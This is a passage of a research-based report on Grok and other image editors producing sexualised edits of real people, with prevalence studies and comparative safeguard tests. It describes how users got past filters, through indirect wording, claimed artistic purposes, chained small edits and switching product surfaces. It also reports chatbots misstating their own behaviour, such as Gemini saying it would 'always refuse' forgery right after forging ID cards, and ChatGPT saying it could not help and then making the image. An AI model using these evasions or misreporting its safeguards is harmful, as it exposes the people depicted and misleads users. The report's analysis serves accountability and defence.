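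The proportion was nearly the same in two January samples. Women made up 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's images, and CIR's figures imply that about 79 per cent of the sexualised requests concerned women. The three studies agree despite using different material and definitions, so the figure of four in five is among the better-supported facts about the episode.

Part of the imbalance arises because users chose photographs of women far more often than photographs of men. Women were the subject of 74 per cent of all the pictures of people in Bouchaud's sample, whatever they were wearing. Users also sexualised women more often. His percentages imply that about 60 per cent of the pictures of women showed minimal attire, against about 40 per cent of the pictures of men. The women also looked younger, with a median apparent age of 22.5 against 31.5 for the men, though a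 model guessed these ages from their faces.

It is much harder to say how many targets are private people. Fontana and colleagues assign the target entries to these roles:

| Role of the target | Share of target entries |
|---|---|
| Content creator | 25.1% |
| Celebrity | 23.9% |
| Private individual | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creator | 6.2% |
| Politician | 5.3% |

The model assigned the correct role in only 52 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. The two human annotators also often disagreed, because a picture and a sparse X profile seldom reveal whether someone posts for a living or just for friends. Fontana and colleagues regard 22.7 per cent as a conservative figure for private individuals, since some people in the other categories may also be private, but some of those labelled private may equally be creators with a following. Most of the model's mistakes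 were among private individuals, content creators and "other". Celebrities and politicians, who together account for about 29 per cent of the entries, were easier to tell apart from the rest. It seems safe to conclude that most targets were not famous, but the labels are too unreliable to give a precise share for private people.

Even when users targeted famous people, they chose many different ones. The two people named most often, both entertainers, each appeared in 28 conversations, less than 2 per cent of the total. Musk was also among the most frequent names. An opt-out list of the best-known people would therefore have prevented only a small part of the abuse.

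Bouchaud found even fewer famous people in December. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6 per cent of his images, and about a third of the roughly 350 people it identified were politicians. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Bouchaud looked at images of every kind and Gemini would not recognise a minor influencer.

Private people may make up a smaller share of targets on X than elsewhere. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied an anonymous forum where users ask one another for sexual fakes of real people. They identified 24,105 such images and videos from 41 days in early 2026, and 55.8 per cent showed people who were not celebrities. Requests about non-celebrities outnumbered those about celebrities by nearly three to one. They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. That definition would cover many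 of the content creators in the Grok sample, so the difference from X is probably larger than the raw percentages show.

Cui and colleagues conclude that such users are increasingly targeting people in their own social circles. Anonymity probably contributes, because a man who wants a fake picture of a colleague can ask on such a forum without giving his name, whereas on X he has to ask from his own account, in a thread she may read. The researchers' software for telling celebrities from other people was right on 88 of 100 test images, and its error rate is too low to explain a gap of this size.

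### A few users make many of the requests

In the Fontana sample, 19,998 users asked Grok for an image, and 839 of them, or 4.2 per cent, had at least one confirmed NSII case. Most of the 839 had only one, but the 170 who had more accounted for 56.2 per cent of all cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20.3 per cent, an average of 34 cases each.

A sample will understate this repetition, because someone with one case in the data may have made twenty others when the researchers weren't collecting. There were therefore probably more than 170 habitual users, though the study also shows that many people who made such images were not habitual users. Banning the nine most active accounts would have removed only a fifth of the sampled cases.

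CIR likewise found that prolific accounts made a substantial part of the abusive requests. Of the twenty most active accounts, six had joined X in 2025, but several were old, which counts against the idea that people mainly opened new accounts to hide their identity. The accounts CIR could locate were spread across at least ten countries, although location data are often unreliable.

The people asking appear to be mostly men. Bouchaud ran face-analysis software on the profile pictures of users who had requested images, and 83.1 per cent of the faces it found looked male. Of the first names found in usernames, 83.5 per cent were male. But only 30.2 per cent of the profile pictures showed a face and only 27 per cent of the usernames contained a first name, and users who hide both may differ from those who don't. The figures also include people who asked for something harmless.

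### More explicit images on Grok's app and website

All these samples come from public threads on X. Outsiders see only a small part of what users make in Grok's separate app or on its website. Some of those images become visible because a chatbot's share function can make a conversation publicly accessible even when nobody has posted it on a social network, as AI Forensics points out.

On 7 January, WIRED reported on AI Forensics' analysis of about 800 items recovered from Grok's app and website. The items included videos and were far more graphic than what @Grok was posting on X, with full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics classed almost a tenth as photorealistic sexual material in which the people looked very young. It then examined 2,000 user conversations, on 19 January according to Euronews (2026). The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some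 showed deepfakes of political figures. When AI Forensics suspected that media showed minors, it reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of CSAM.

These findings show that Grok made such material outside X, but not how much of the app's output was sexual. AI Forensics gives no exact share for the 2,000 conversations and does not explain in its brief how it chose them. People who share links to sexual videos may also be quite unlike those who use the app to tidy up holiday photos. xAI had offered adult content on the website since August 2025, so much of the material may have shown invented adults, which would make it sexual but not NSII.

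At least two things could explain the difference between the surfaces. xAI allowed more on the website than on X, and website users could make pictures without anyone watching. The evidence can't show which mattered more. The 3 per cent figure from public threads should not be applied to Grok as a whole, because it leaves out the surfaces where the most explicit known material came from.

Real people were still among the subjects months later. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June 2026 WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without consent, with targets including celebrities and a politician. Some of the pictures were clearly animated, while others looked like photographs. Reviewers can easily recognise a celebrity but cannot tell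 by sight whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a real person, so this kind of review will tend to miss private individuals.

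## How do unwanted requests get past a product's safeguards?

An unwanted image reaches the user only if every check in the product lets it through. Some users disguise their requests to pass these checks. Others ask openly and succeed, and some get an unwanted image even though they asked for something harmless.

### Ordinary requests with unintended results

Image editors often change things about a person that the user didn't mention. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) gave six editors headshots of celebrities and four instructions in a row, about hair, hats, glasses or the direction of the head. Across about a million images, the editors made an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. For example, some editors also turned the hair brown when asked for a bob.

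One poor performer raises that average with 64 to 68 changes per 100 instructions, while the other five range from about 14 to 28. The researchers counted changes by having Google's Gemini list the features of each face before and after an edit. Its lists matched those of human annotators only about 80 per cent of the time, so some of the counted changes are probably labelling errors.

Nearly all the editors made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people. Beards and moustaches are two of the eight features on the list, so an editor has more to alter on a man's face, but that can't explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned men.

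Editors can also change skin colour when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available editors on 84 portraits balanced by race, gender and age. The prompts asked for each person to be shown in 20 ways, for instance as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and never mentioned race, skin or gender. Two AI models compared the pictures and judged the skin lighter in 62 to 71 per cent of the results, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75 per cent for Black and Indian people and 44 per cent for white people. Human raters who scored 500 of the edits also saw differences by race, but the average shift they saw was only about a third as large, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

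Neither study measured changes to body shape. Seo and colleagues report apparent age only as an average that includes edits meant to make people older, so we can learn little from it about unrequested ageing.

Ordinary filters can't catch such changes, because the request is harmless and the finished picture looks harmless unless it is compared with the original. Developers therefore have to test what else a successful edit changes, and for which people. Seo and colleagues reduced the racial shifts in one editor by adding a written description of the person's features to each instruction, but the editor then made the requested change less fully.

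Unrequested sexualisation is more serious, and the evidence on it is weaker. One possible cause is that many developers tune image generators with a reward model, which scores pictures for quality or how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from harmless text prompts, such as a person holding a phone, and repeatedly adjusted the random starting noise to raise the picture's score. With a reward model called PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier marked as at least slightly unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some of the women lost clothing or took on sexual poses.

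PickScore's developers trained it on the choices of anonymous visitors to a web app, who picked the picture they liked better. It probably learned that many of them preferred pictures of women wearing fewer clothes. The experiment used text-to-image generators and optimised each picture for its PickScore, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens in a mass-market editor. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), which also concerns text-to-image models, found that some marketed as trained only on safe material still produced sexualised pictures when nobody had tried to get round their safeguards.

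The evidence that Grok adds nudity users didn't request is anecdotal, and in each case the user had already steered it toward sexual content. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* recounts how a reporter for The Verge tried Grok's video generator in August 2025 with an innocuous prompt and the "Spicy" setting, and got topless videos of a famous singer without asking for nudity. In February 2026 another Verge reporter asked Grok to undress photographs of himself, and according to ProPakistani (2026) it added genitals that he had not explicitly requested. A filter on the instruction can't stop the system from adding content the instruction doesn't mention. No one appears to have measured how often editors sexualise an ordinary portrait when the user hasn't steered them that way.

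### Plain requests that the product allows

In a plain request, the user states what they want. It succeeds if the policy permits the result or the filter isn't set to stop it. In May 2025, @Grok refused full nudity but put strangers in underwear. The filter may have been working as xAI had set it, but that setting was too permissive.

Undisguised requests still worked after xAI tightened the limit in January 2026. Every case that Fontana and colleagues confirmed in February and March began with an explicit request. Nine journalists tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it sometimes complied even when they warned that the person in the picture did not consent.

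Lawsuits blame this permissiveness on Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that filed a class action in March, alleges that the prompt told Grok to assume "good intent" even when a request's wording suggested that the subject was young. A complaint summarised in Open Class Actions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI* alleges that the published prompt set "no restrictions on adult sexual content". That instruction could refer to invented adults, so it would not by itself authorise NSII, but a model that receives it needs a separate, firm rule about real people.

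To fix this kind of failure, the developer has to change the policy or the threshold at which the filter blocks. Adding more forbidden words does not help. Testers can find the problem before release with little effort by typing the bluntest requests they can think of.

### Requests that get round a check

*Indirect wording* defeats a filter that looks for particular words. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its safeguards included classifiers that check for keywords. A developer can add each newly discovered phrase to the list, but innocuous phrases also appear in legitimate requests, so the filter refuses more of those as the list grows and still misses phrases not yet discovered. Defenders should therefore judge a request by what the picture would show. xAI has since told the commissioner that it is testing a system that takes a prompt's context into account.

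Users can get past a filter that judges each edit separately by making a series of small changes, as Fontana and colleagues describe. In some cases the user attached a second picture, and the sexual meaning came from the pictures and the text together. Each record in their study centres on a single request, so the study documents combinations of changes better than long series of edits.

Small changes can add up over a series of harmless edits. In tests by Nair and colleagues, pictures from most editors lost between 22 and 32 per cent of their measured likeness to the person over four edits. A check that compares each picture only with the one before it can miss this drift, so the defender has to keep the first photograph and compare the latest result with that.

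A *claimed context*, such as art or fiction, can get a request past a check that accepts the user's stated purpose. *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a consumer-protection complaint, cites a press report that users got past Grok's January safeguards by claiming an artistic purpose. X and xAI argued to the Canadian commissioner that people use the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

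Some users' claims about why they want an image are sincere, but a developer can't verify any of them. Sincerity also makes little difference to the person in the photograph, because a sexualised picture made for art exposes them just as much. It is therefore safer to base a rule on who is in the picture and what it shows than on why the user wants it. Such a rule can still allow fiction about invented people.

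*Moving to another surface* works when the developer has applied a block to one place and not to the model behind it. In January xAI blocked sexualised deepfakes on the @Grok account six days before it did so on Grok's other surfaces. X's public announcement was narrower still. It covered public posts on X, with further restrictions only in unspecified places where such content is illegal, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Quartz pointed out that a company that blocks by country is conceding that the capability still exists. A defender can guard against this by applying one rule wherever people can reach the model and testing every surface before announcing a fix.

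### Did users circumvent Grok's safeguards?

xAI has kept to the account that it and X gave the Canadian commissioner, in which "adversarial users" got past the safeguards with innocuous terms. In July 2026 it sued a user whom it accuses of making illegal sexual images with Grok. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. According to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026), the complaint calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and says that the man designed misleading prompts.

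Critics say users had little or nothing to circumvent. In January 2026, more than 30 US attorneys general wrote to xAI that the ability to make such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies in November. Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a lagging product. The company answered that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

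These arguments come from parties to a dispute, and the critics don't always describe the same failure. Baltimore's complaint alleges that Grok sexualised people "with minimal prompting" and also that its safeguards were "easily circumvented". Both can be true of a product with several interfaces and changing rules.

There is some evidence for the companies' side, since safeguards existed and users got round them. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, which identified substitute terms users chose to evade the safeguards. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports that, according to xAI, Grok refused some of the defendant's prompts. Quartz reported that The Verge still got sexualised edits after the block of 14 January by rewording its requests slightly.

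However, the companies' account does not explain the surge, because plain requests succeeded before, during and after it. Such requests appear in the press reports from May and January and in the Fontana sample. The Verge reporter also made a plain request in February when he asked Grok to undress photographs of himself. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, Grok complied free of charge in the app, on X and on the website. The reporter had consented, but Grok had no way to verify that.

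xAI's own list of repairs points the same way. Its response to the commissioner's preliminary findings included new safeguards to "better identify and reject user requests to remove or alter clothing". An open request to undress somebody is about the first thing a filter for this purpose should recognise, and months after the surge xAI was still improving its ability to do so.

The evidence can't show what proportion of requests were disguised. Fontana and colleagues and CIR both used methods that favour the requests that are easiest to recognise, so indirect requests could have been far more numerous than plain ones without appearing in either study. The companies hold the fullest record of what users typed, but the commissioner repeated their claim without giving a count of disguised requests.

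The two accounts may partly describe different pictures. If Grok granted requests for underwear and swimwear but refused nudity, only users who wanted nudity had reason to disguise their requests. This is a guess, but it would fit both the refusals reported in May and the companies' statement that people used innocuous terms to get *explicit* images. It would also explain why honest observers could find many plain requests and many disguised ones.

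Users also copy prompts they have seen work. Someone may have devised an indirect phrase to defeat a filter, but people who repeat it from a public thread need no skill and may not know that it avoids a filter. Calling all of these users adversarial overstates how strong the safeguards were.

The companies' account also doesn't explain why nothing stopped the images themselves. Even if every successful request had been disguised, clever wording would only explain why a check on the instruction failed, since an image looks the same whatever words produced it. xAI told the commissioner that it filtered outputs as well as inputs, so its output filter must have either missed each of these images or been set to allow it.

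Filtering is harder for a product that permits adult content. A filter that blocks all nudity would also block the adult content xAI sells, so its classifier has to distinguish real people from invented ones. But when a user has supplied a photograph, or replied to one on X, there is good reason to suspect that the person is real.

The published record supports permissive design much better than deliberate design. It does not prove that xAI wanted the outcome, which is what "a feature, not a bug" implies. Both companies told the commissioner that they never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. A company that wanted an edgy product and took too little care over the consequences would have left much the same evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports an allegation that xAI knew the danger and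 chose to capitalise on demand for the images, but proving that would take internal documents.

### Why the answer matters for the remedy

When plain requests get past the safeguards, banning one user doesn't stop others from typing a request that works. The companies say they have banned users, reported them to the police and closed the gaps those users found. That is a sensible response if a few determined people defeated sound safeguards.

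If the product was too permissive, the developer has to change what the product will make, and the burden shifts to the developer to prove that its safeguards work. The Canadian commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image tool everywhere they offered it until they could demonstrate that their safeguards worked. The companies replied that suspension was not warranted, but agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring for sexualised deepfakes. The commissioner also found that, with forethought, they could have built a less invasive editor at comparable cost.

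That finding is easiest to defend for plain requests. No test before release will uncover every phrase that users may invent, so a developer that misses an obscure one may still have been reasonably careful. Failing to test an obvious request is much harder to excuse, particularly after newspapers had printed it.

The attorneys general asked xAI to let X users control whether Grok can edit their content. If xAI enforced that setting everywhere Grok is available, a request to edit a protected post would fail even if it were disguised, but someone could still save the photograph and upload it again.

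## Do other companies' image editors behave the same way?

Anyone who saves a photograph from X can upload it to ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI instead of Grok. Users have obtained sexualised pictures of real women from some of these products too, along with forged identity cards and false news reports. But in the one direct comparison of plain requests for sexualised edits, which Reuters made early in 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined to produce any images. Reuters used the same or nearly the same prompts that its journalists had tried on Grok, which sometimes complied.

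In November 2026, Yang and colleagues compared image editors from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba on a fixed set of pictures and instructions. This is the most systematic test of what editors block, but it did not include Grok.

### A grid of pictures and instructions

The test used 660 pictures, half of them safe and half unsafe. They covered eleven subjects from OpenAI's content policy, including violence, hate, sexual content and politics. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers scored an existing collection with OpenAI's moderation software, then took the safe pictures with the lowest scores and the unsafe ones with the highest.

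Each system received every picture with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three were meant to reduce risk, such as blurring anything sensitive. The other three were unsafe instructions to add or emphasise harmful content. Because the instructions were the same for every picture, any difference between the results for safe and unsafe pictures must come from the pictures.

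Yang and colleagues derive three measures from this grid, each a percentage of requests that the system blocked:

- Over-refusal covers neutral edits to safe pictures and risk-reducing edits to any picture. A good system scores low.
- Refusal of unsafe intent covers unsafe instructions on any picture. A good system scores high.
- Refusal of neutral edits to unsafe pictures covers requests such as brightening a violent photograph. The researchers treat a high score as good but call this debatable.

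They tested one Google model (gemini-2.5-flash-image), one OpenAI model (gpt-image-1-mini) and the two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor.

| System | Over-refusal | Refusal of unsafe intent | Refusal of neutral edits to unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14.0% | 87.1% | 24.2% |
| OpenAI | 11.5% | 81.6% | 22.4% |
| Qwen, through Alibaba's interface | 4.7% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen, on the researchers' machine | 0% | 0% | 0% |

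Alibaba's interface returned an image for more than 90% of openly unsafe instructions, so the range across companies is much wider than the difference between Google and OpenAI.

### Do editors react to words more than to pictures?

When the instruction was unsafe, it made almost no difference whether the picture was safe. Gemini allowed 13.1 per cent of unsafe instructions on safe pictures and 12.7 per cent on unsafe ones, and OpenAI's model allowed 18.5 and 18.3 per cent. The picture did matter when the instruction was neutral. Gemini blocked 10.6 per cent of neutral edits to safe pictures and 24.2 per cent of those to unsafe pictures, and OpenAI's model blocked 6.8 and 22.4 per cent. The phrase "vision-blind" in the study's title is therefore too strong for these two systems, but they clearly reacted more to dangerous words than to dangerous pictures.

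This is less clearly a fault. Brightening a violent photograph that already exists adds little harm, and a newspaper's picture desk might do so every day. An unsafe instruction asks for new harmful content, so a safeguard against new harm should give the instruction more weight. The results for risk-reducing edits are harder to defend. Both systems blocked about a fifth of the requests to blur or soften an unsafe picture, almost as many as they blocked when the request was neutral, such as sharpening the picture.

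Sexual pictures are the exception to the pattern. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2 per cent of requests on safe sexual pictures and 24.4 per cent on unsafe ones. OpenAI's model allowed 60.4 and 14.8 per cent. Even if both systems refused every unsafe instruction, Gemini must have blocked at least 63 per cent of the neutral and risk-reducing edits to unsafe sexual pictures, and OpenAI's model at least 78 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because companies have been developing nudity detectors for over a decade. By contrast, OpenAI's model treated safe and unsafe pictures in the hate category almost identically.

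This strength is of limited use against NSII, because the uploaded photograph is usually a harmless picture of a clothed person. A nudity detector helps only if the product also runs it on the finished picture. The test provides little evidence about that case, because its instructions had to suit any picture, so none involved changing a particular person's clothes.

The researchers also tried the nine instructions on 200 ordinary photographs unrelated to the restricted subjects. Over-refusal fell to 3.6 per cent for Gemini and 0.7 per cent for OpenAI's model, from about 10.9 and 7.0 per cent on the safe pictures in the main test. (The published figures of 14.0 and 11.5 per cent also include unsafe pictures.) But OpenAI's model now refused only 68.5 per cent of the unsafe instructions, while Gemini refused 88.8 per cent. This is the more worrying result for OpenAI because most people upload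 ordinary photographs, although some of the pictures its model returned may have been harmless.

OpenAI's model also refused one of the unsafe instructions every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although the moderation software gave both the same score. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reacts to particular words. Another explanation is that the model responds to the instructions' meaning and reasonably treats them differently, because the first asked for new unsafe content and the second only for more emphasis on what was already there.

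All these figures are for older models, which the researchers accessed through developer interfaces. ChatGPT and the Gemini app may have different filters from those interfaces, so the evidence on what ordinary users can get comes mostly from journalists.

### Sexualised edits with Gemini and ChatGPT

WIRED reported that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of fully clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, often without consent, and exchanging advice on how to do it. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relayed the report on 24 December 2025, the day after X began adding its edit button. The following month, a US Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff, *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), cited the same report and described a case in which one user asked for such an edit and another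 supplied it.

Some users traded ways around the filters, but WIRED's testers succeeded with simple prompts on both products, according to Legal Service India. On X, too, some people disguised their requests and many did not need to. Google said it bans sexually explicit content and keeps improving its systems. OpenAI said it forbids altering someone's likeness without consent, and acknowledged that it had relaxed some limits on depicting adult bodies.

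It is unclear why both products complied in December and refused the prompts from Reuters a few weeks later. The companies may have tightened their filters after the publicity. The Reuters prompts may also have been easier to recognise, because some stated that the person had not consented. ChatGPT's refusal cited the missing consent and the change to the person's clothing.

In October, Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers had got past OpenAI's and Google's nudity filters, and that newer models were said to be more vulnerable than older ones.

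In a Guardian test of a non-sexual request, published on 1 October 2026, a reporter gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini an AI-made picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok did so at once. Gemini first refused on grounds of consent, then made the picture when the reporter reworded the request.

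ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. But *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that both ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that removing a dress would expose the body, whereas a hijab is only a head covering. After refusing, Grok offered a less explicit version in which the dress might be replaced with underwear. This was nine months after the surge, and the offer undercuts the refusal because so many of the women on X had objected to being shown in underwear.

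The woman in the Guardian's test did not exist, so the test harmed nobody, but Gemini first responded as if she were real, and the other products had no reliable way to determine whether she was. OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment. A filter that checks only for exposed skin will always allow this edit, however much it matters to the person depicted.

Some smaller products remove hijabs without being asked. A writer for the newspaper Dawn uploaded photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools, and 22 of them replaced the hijab with invented hair. The other three gave inconsistent results.

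### Meta's three-day experiment with Instagram photographs

In July 2026 Meta released a feature similar to X's edit button. Its new image model, Muse Image, let Meta AI chatbot users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that the feature was on by default and that Meta did not notify the people depicted, who had to opt out.

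The consumer group Public Citizen called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out. Meta answered that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. This did not address many critics' objection to any use of someone's face without permission, however innocent the picture.

Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after launch. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, quote its admission that the feature "missed the mark". The press reports concern consent and do not describe a wave of sexualised pictures, so we can't tell whether Meta's filters would have blocked them. The withdrawal shows that a company can disconnect an editor from other people's profiles within days.

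### False news pictures

Nano Banana Pro, the image model Google released in November 2025, did badly in an early test of political and commercial falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked it to illustrate 30 false claims then circulating online. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, report that the model illustrated all 30 at the first attempt. In three cases it added convincing details nobody had asked for, such as a real news presenter. All nine prompts about public figures produced images.

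Google asked to see the pictures and then did not comment. NewsGuard used only text prompts, so it tested image generation and not editing, although Nano Banana Pro can do both. NewsGuard also did not try the 30 claims on other companies' models, so there are no results to compare with Google's.

In August 2026, the German newsroom CORRECTIV compared four chatbots by asking them to make fake posts that carried eight false claims and appeared to come from real news organisations. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT made most of the posts immediately and the rest after simple workarounds, and its fakes were the most convincing. In one run, ChatGPT wrote that it could not help but made the picture anyway, which suggests that nothing connected the refusal in the text to the image generator.

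Gemini also complied, though with visible errors. Microsoft's Copilot imitated a German news programme but always added a small "AI-Generated" label. Meta AI produced an image in only one case, and that image left out the false claim. ChatGPT imitated German outlets but not the BBC or the New York Times. OpenAI did not explain this difference, saying only that it keeps improving its safeguards and that deception breaks its rules. CORRECTIV warns that other prompts or outlets could produce a different ranking.

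Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, tested whether AI image tools would make fake election pictures. Every tool made convincing ones. The center retested six generators in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports a real improvement at only one of the companies behind them.

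That company appears to be OpenAI. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had sometimes made realistic pictures. OpenAI had also fixed an inconsistency between two versions of ChatGPT. The slower one had refused to remove a mark identifying a government memo as fictional, while the faster one had removed it on request.

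Others had become more permissive. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, though some of the order's text was garbled.

Ahmed also found that a product may grant a request while quietly leaving out the incriminating detail. Asked for a scene of ballot tampering, Runway, an image and video generator, drew ordinary letters instead of ballots. This is a sensible compromise only if the image isn't edited elsewhere. When the testers uploaded it to Gemini, the editor replaced the letters with ballots. Neither company could see both the original request and the later edit.

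OpenAI's improvement may not have lasted, or may have been narrow. Five days after Ahmed's article, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator had made false pictures about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that the generator had also made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. The Brennan Center had asked mainly about fraud at the polls, so OpenAI may have fixed that subject and not others. Or the new model may have lost a protection the old one had.

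### Forged documents

Image editors are well suited to forging documents, because a good forgery changes only the name and face. In *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, Abrar describes 2026 tests by the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab, which gave four chatbots a sample national identity card and a stock photograph of a man with an invented name.

Gemini and Grok changed the photograph, names and number on the card without a warning. Gemini's version closely resembled a real card, apart from a visible watermark, while Grok's had a badly stretched photograph. ChatGPT swapped the photograph but refused to change the names, then made some of those changes in a later picture. Anthropic's Claude, which has no image generator, pasted crude overlays onto the card and repeatedly warned that forgery was illegal, then refused to alter the signature.

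Dismislab then asked for a Malaysian card for the country's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and an Arizona card for Donald Trump. Claude refused both. ChatGPT changed the photograph on the Malaysian card but refused to change the personal details, and it responded similarly to the Arizona request. Gemini and Grok made both cards, though some of Grok's showed the wrong person.

Claude and ChatGPT were stricter about well-known politicians than about an unknown Bangladeshi. Dismislab changed the person's country and fame together, so the tests can't show which mattered. Either would be a poor basis for protection, since a forger is more likely to need a card in an unknown person's name than in the president's. Dismislab did not test whether any of the cards would pass an identity check.

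All four companies forbid fraud in their published policies. Just after Gemini had made several forged identity cards, Dismislab asked whether it would forge one, and it replied that it would "always refuse", however the user framed the request. Gemini had given NewsGuard a similar assurance about false information. A chatbot describes its own safeguards by predicting plausible text, so its description should carry almost no weight as evidence.

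### Two cases from 2024

These problems predate the current editors. In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-made pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and one post drew more than 47 million views before it was removed. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the pictures to online groups whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free tool that generated pictures from text. Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*. Users didn't need to upload a photograph of Swift, presumably because the model had been trained on many.

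Microsoft first said that it could not reproduce the pictures. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* quotes the company's statement that the filters were running and that it had found no evidence anyone had bypassed them. If the pictures did come from Designer, this statement implies that working filters let them through.

Microsoft nevertheless strengthened its prompt filtering, and 404 Media confirmed that the known loopholes no longer worked. But the fix was incomplete. Neowin reports that an employee who had already warned about Designer came forward with more evidence that its safeguards failed, and that Microsoft blocked more prompts a few days later.

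The second case is Reimagine, an editor that Google launched on its Pixel 9 phones in August 2024. Users could type an instruction to change the objects and background in a photograph, but not the people, as Information Age's *Google Pixel's realistic AI photos abandon reality* explains. This limit ruled out the most direct way to make NSII but did not prevent false scenes. Reviewers at The Verge added corpses, bombs and drugs to ordinary photographs, and MacRumors' *Google's Pixel AI Image Creation and Editing Tools Are Kind of Terrifying* (2024) notes that the results were hard to recognise as edits.

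A Google spokesperson told The Media Leader that some prompts "can challenge these tools' guardrails" and that the company would keep refining them. A later phone review, *7 wild photos the Pixel 9's Reimagine feature can generate*, found that Google had blocked the most obvious ways to make offensive pictures. Google kept the feature and continued to promote it after the next generation of phones came out.

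Google made a larger change to what it allowed its other products to do. In 2024 Reimagine did not edit people, and Pixel Studio, an image generator on the same phones, did not draw them at all. By May 2025 Gemini users could edit photographs of themselves and others, and by that November Google's newest model would put presidents in invented news reports. A ban on editing people is crude, but it is much easier to enforce than a rule that allows only some edits. Google presumably dropped the ban because editing people is what customers most want.

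### What can be compared fairly

The most reliable comparisons come from tests that gave several products the same request at about the same time. The products rank differently from test to test. ChatGPT refused the sexualised edits that Reuters requested and was more cautious than Gemini or Grok with identity cards, but it made more convincing false news posts than any of its three competitors in CORRECTIV's test. Meta AI did best in that test but was getting worse in the Brennan Center's. Most of these tests used a few dozen requests or fewer, and a product can respond differently to the same request on another day.

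Policies also differ, so a picture that counts as a failure for one company may be allowed by another. xAI sells adult content, while OpenAI's and Google's filters have to enforce different rules. But a written policy is a poor guide to what a product blocks. Yang and colleagues' survey of policies found that OpenAI explicitly prohibits the kind of political content they tested, while Google does not address it. Yet OpenAI's model allowed 70.4 per cent of the requests involving unsafe political pictures, and Gemini allowed only 34.8 per cent.

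Outsiders can't compare the amount of abuse across companies because ChatGPT and Gemini, unlike @Grok, return pictures only to the user. Outsiders see only the pictures that someone posts elsewhere. The lack of a figure in the millions for other companies therefore doesn't show that their users made few such pictures.

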